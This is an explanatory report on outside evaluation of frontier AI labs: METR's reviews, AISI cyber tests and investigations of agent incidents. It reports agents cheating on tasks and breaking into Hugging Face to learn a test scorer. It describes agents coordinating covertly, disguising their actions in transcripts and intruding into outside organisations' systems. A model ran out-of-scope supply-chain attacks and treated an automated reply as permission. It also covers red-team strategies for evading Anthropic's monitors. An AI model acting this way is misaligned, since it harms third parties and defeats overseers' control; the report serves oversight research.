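Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that would measure an object believed to contain weapon material and show inspectors only whether it passed, to keep its design secret. They built prototypes but never put the system into regular use. An enclave could similarly test a model and reveal only the result, but China would have to trust that the hardware had no hidden weakness, since the chips that run leading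 American models come from an American company, Nvidia. A mathematical proof would remove the need for that trust, but only for claims narrow enough to make the proof practical.

Two rival countries might more easily accept inspection by a third. From 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, studied how a non-nuclear state could help verify that a nuclear one had dismantled its warheads. For AI, both rivals would have to agree on a country with enough experts and good enough security, and that country might be tempted to pass what it learned to its own developers.

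Claims are easiest to check when the results give neither side an advantage. Each government could test whether its model obeys an instruction to stop, using harmless questions supplied by the other's experts. It would run the test under agreed conditions and return only the pass rate. The result would reassure the other government only if it could also verify which model was tested, and the test would not cover the military models that each side probably fears most.

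## What has outside scrutiny found, and what changed as a result?

In 2023, METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. It said that it had audited neither model, although some people had taken the work for an audit. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements, so it had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. OpenAI did not let METR fine-tune GPT-4 or test the released version, which was more capable in some relevant ways.

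A year later there was even less outside testing. In 2024, AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, looked for cases of companies letting outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. It found one recent case, in which Google DeepMind gave the UK's AISI access to a model with its safety training in place and did not allow fine-tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to be giving outsiders such access. Companies did invite specialists to red-team their models, but the blog estimated that each specialist spent about 10 hours red-teaming, while an evaluation team might spend 10,000 hours developing its tests. The blog relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential work.

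### Unreleased models at four companies

By early 2026, METR had much more access. Between 16 February and 16 March, it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, to find out whether they could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

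In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected this to change substantially within months.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that training rewards models for appearing to finish their tasks, so an agent running out of computing power has a reason to take more, even if it has no secret plan. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

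The most detailed evidence about opportunity came from Anthropic, where red-teamer David Rein spent three weeks imagining he was a hostile Claude. He found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring and suspected it had 5 to 20 other basic ones. But the models were bad at exploiting such weaknesses. Rein wrote 16 strategies that would work against the monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell them apart. He estimated Anthropic would catch a hostile model within days, or weeks at most.

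Anthropic was the first company to invite an outsider to do this, so METR had no comparable test of the other three companies' defences and had to rely more on what those companies told it. Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers would not have known if the one with the worst problems had done so.

METR also made concessions to preserve its relationships with the companies. It objected to relatively few redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers learn that the risk existed at all four, but not where it was greatest. METR still thought the deeper access had been worthwhile. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said it had put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier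 projects had needed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months after METR published its report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

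Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but could not rule out subtler ones. In every case they saw where agents reasoned in writing about altering transcripts, the agents wrote about fooling the scorer, not people.

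OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some transcripts the investigators had already seen. The later set mattered because a sample of intruders can't show how many agents read the messages and declined to take part. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, and they say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding.

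The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. If they averaged a million tokens each, one person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 36 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore used AI agents for most of the analysis, which took about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

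The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators found no case of an analysis agent lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. The message counts and the broad course of events are probably more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents were thinking, because those accounts depended more on which passages the AI chose.

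It is hard to say what OpenAI would have missed without the investigators, because OpenAI used their work in its own report and comparing the two can't show who discovered what. They did obtain some evidence by asking for it, including the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system in June.

The agreed questions also left out much of what a regulator would want to know, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI had asked for a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR had previously proposed investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and it acknowledged that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

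### A fourth incident at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cyber tests that were supposed to run offline. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It said the two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without the search, the public might never have learned of them.

In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some tests with internet access. The missed tests included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic found the incident because it had to prepare for METR's review, before METR had examined anything.

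Anthropic also changed its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it had said they were closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. After experiments with edited transcripts, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. It also reported that one type of monitor it had introduced would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic did this analysis itself. It may have been more careful because it knew METR would see the same transcripts, but there is no direct evidence of that.

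METR does not appear to have published its own findings by early December. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described the investigation as under way in October. The agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. METR's newer publication rights at Anthropic also cover incidents, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, but they may not apply to this investigation, which was agreed earlier.

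### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can also check a company's written argument that its models are safe. In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR read drafts, asked for more evidence, and received some of it in writing and some in conversation. Anthropic revised the report several times in the process, and METR revised its review.

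In its next risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was little catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found this conclusion inadequately supported. After discussions with Anthropic, METR issued an updated review and said it expected the company to change the public report accordingly. If Anthropic did so, this is a fairly direct case of an outsider correcting a safety argument, though the correction did not change the model or its use.

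METR has since reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report under very different conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. For the part about automated research, METR could draw on its long study inside the company, which included around 15 interviews with staff.

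In the deeper review, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, a finding that outsiders could not have reached alone. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

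Much of the evidence for acceleration came from models Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from the jump at Mythos. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling of the company's overall pace, so METR needed more than surveys.

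METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reports. Readers cannot fully check this conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions.

### What the UK's tests found

AISI tests what models can do by having them attack simulated computer networks. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network in which AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

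On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 75%, it would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

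| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost of a successful run | $168 | $429 |

The models had some advantages a real attacker would lack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, the models' safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network. Some Windows protections were also off because they did not work well in the simulation. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into any well-defended company, but AISI thinks they could do better with a bigger budget or a person guiding them.

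AISI also tested whether models stay within their instructions. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it a simulated security test and watched for attacks on software outside the test's scope. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, slipping harmful code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did this occasionally after AISI clarified the limits in the instructions.

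Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI considers the experiment's main weakness to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI still thought Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

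AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable when it assessed the model, so a company that publishes an account of an incident helps outsiders look for the same behaviour in the next model. AISI says that finding entirely new kinds of failure is an urgent and unsolved problem.

### Which changes did outsiders cause?

In 2025, the US government's CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but after more analysis it combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time and let an attacker impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as one of the collaborations that improved its products' security.

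The table traces what followed this and later work.

| Outside work | What followed | Did outsiders cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI reports stronger safeguards | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Rein's red-teaming at Anthropic | Anthropic fixed one weakness within a day and was patching others | Yes |
| METR's review of the February risk report | METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version | Yes, if Anthropic revised it |
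| Preparation for METR's incident investigation | Anthropic found a fourth incident, told those affected and widened its search | Indirectly |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident | Yes for the testimony; no public evidence links it to a new safeguard at OpenAI |
| METR's study of Anthropic's pace | Anthropic promised its own analysis and new safety and security measures | Unclear |
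| AISI's Zero Energy test | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to reassess their defences | Yes, though a government agency acted and not the developer |

Outsiders were most clearly effective when they found a specific fault that someone could repair quickly. The NCSC's response shows that a finding can also be useful without the developer's cooperation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the agency advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor. It acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The test made the advice more urgent, but that doesn't show whether organisations followed it.

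Anthropic began some changes on its own. On 31 August, before METR had reported on the incidents, Anthropic described better monitoring, more secure test environments and stricter requirements for its evaluation partners. It had ample reason to do this after the incidents, even without METR. It also added tests for the behaviour it had found.

On the day METR published its November report, Sam McCandlish said Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. It is unclear whether METR's scrutiny led to this promise. A company does not usually plan such a report in a day, so Anthropic had probably started earlier. But METR had been working there since August, and its questions may have shaped the plan. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

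None of these cases shows an outside finding that stopped or delayed a model's release. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra after switching off its standard safeguards, which are designed to block such attacks, and OpenAI then released the model with those safeguards on. OpenAI may have decided that they were sufficient, or received the results too late to change its plans. Private discussions could also have led to changes that neither side announced.

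### Were any findings ignored?

The release of gpt-oss is still the best-documented case of a company rejecting reviewers' recommendations. OpenAI rejected half of them but published its reasons for rejecting the urgent ones. Explaining a refusal shows that the company considered the finding, and it lets outsiders judge the reasons.

The Frontier Risk Report is a more troubling case. METR warned in May that agents inside OpenAI and three other companies could plausibly start operating without permission. According to a presentation OpenAI gave in August, its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. In July, they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have failed to act on METR's warning, or it may have acted on the weaknesses in its private report and missed this one. The public can't tell which, because that report is confidential.

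Rein described one way of deceiving Anthropic's monitors as "a pretty severe vulnerability", but 80,000 Hours reported only that Anthropic was patching problems as they were found. METR planned a second round of assessments for late 2026, which could check whether the four companies had fixed the problems it found in the first.

### Did the reviews leak anything?

None of the published accounts of these reviews describes a leak of weights, dangerous answers or training methods. This is weak evidence that no leak occurred, since a company may not notice one and has little reason to announce it. The Mythos incident in April involved a contractor that evaluated models, but the incident was not part of any of these reviews.

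The reviewers deliberately released some information. METR's November report revealed to Anthropic's rivals how quickly its unreleased models were improving and roughly when it had finished training three of them. Anthropic could have removed these facts but chose not to. AISI's December result showed potential attackers that a model could break into a hardened network for $168, but it also warned defenders of such networks.
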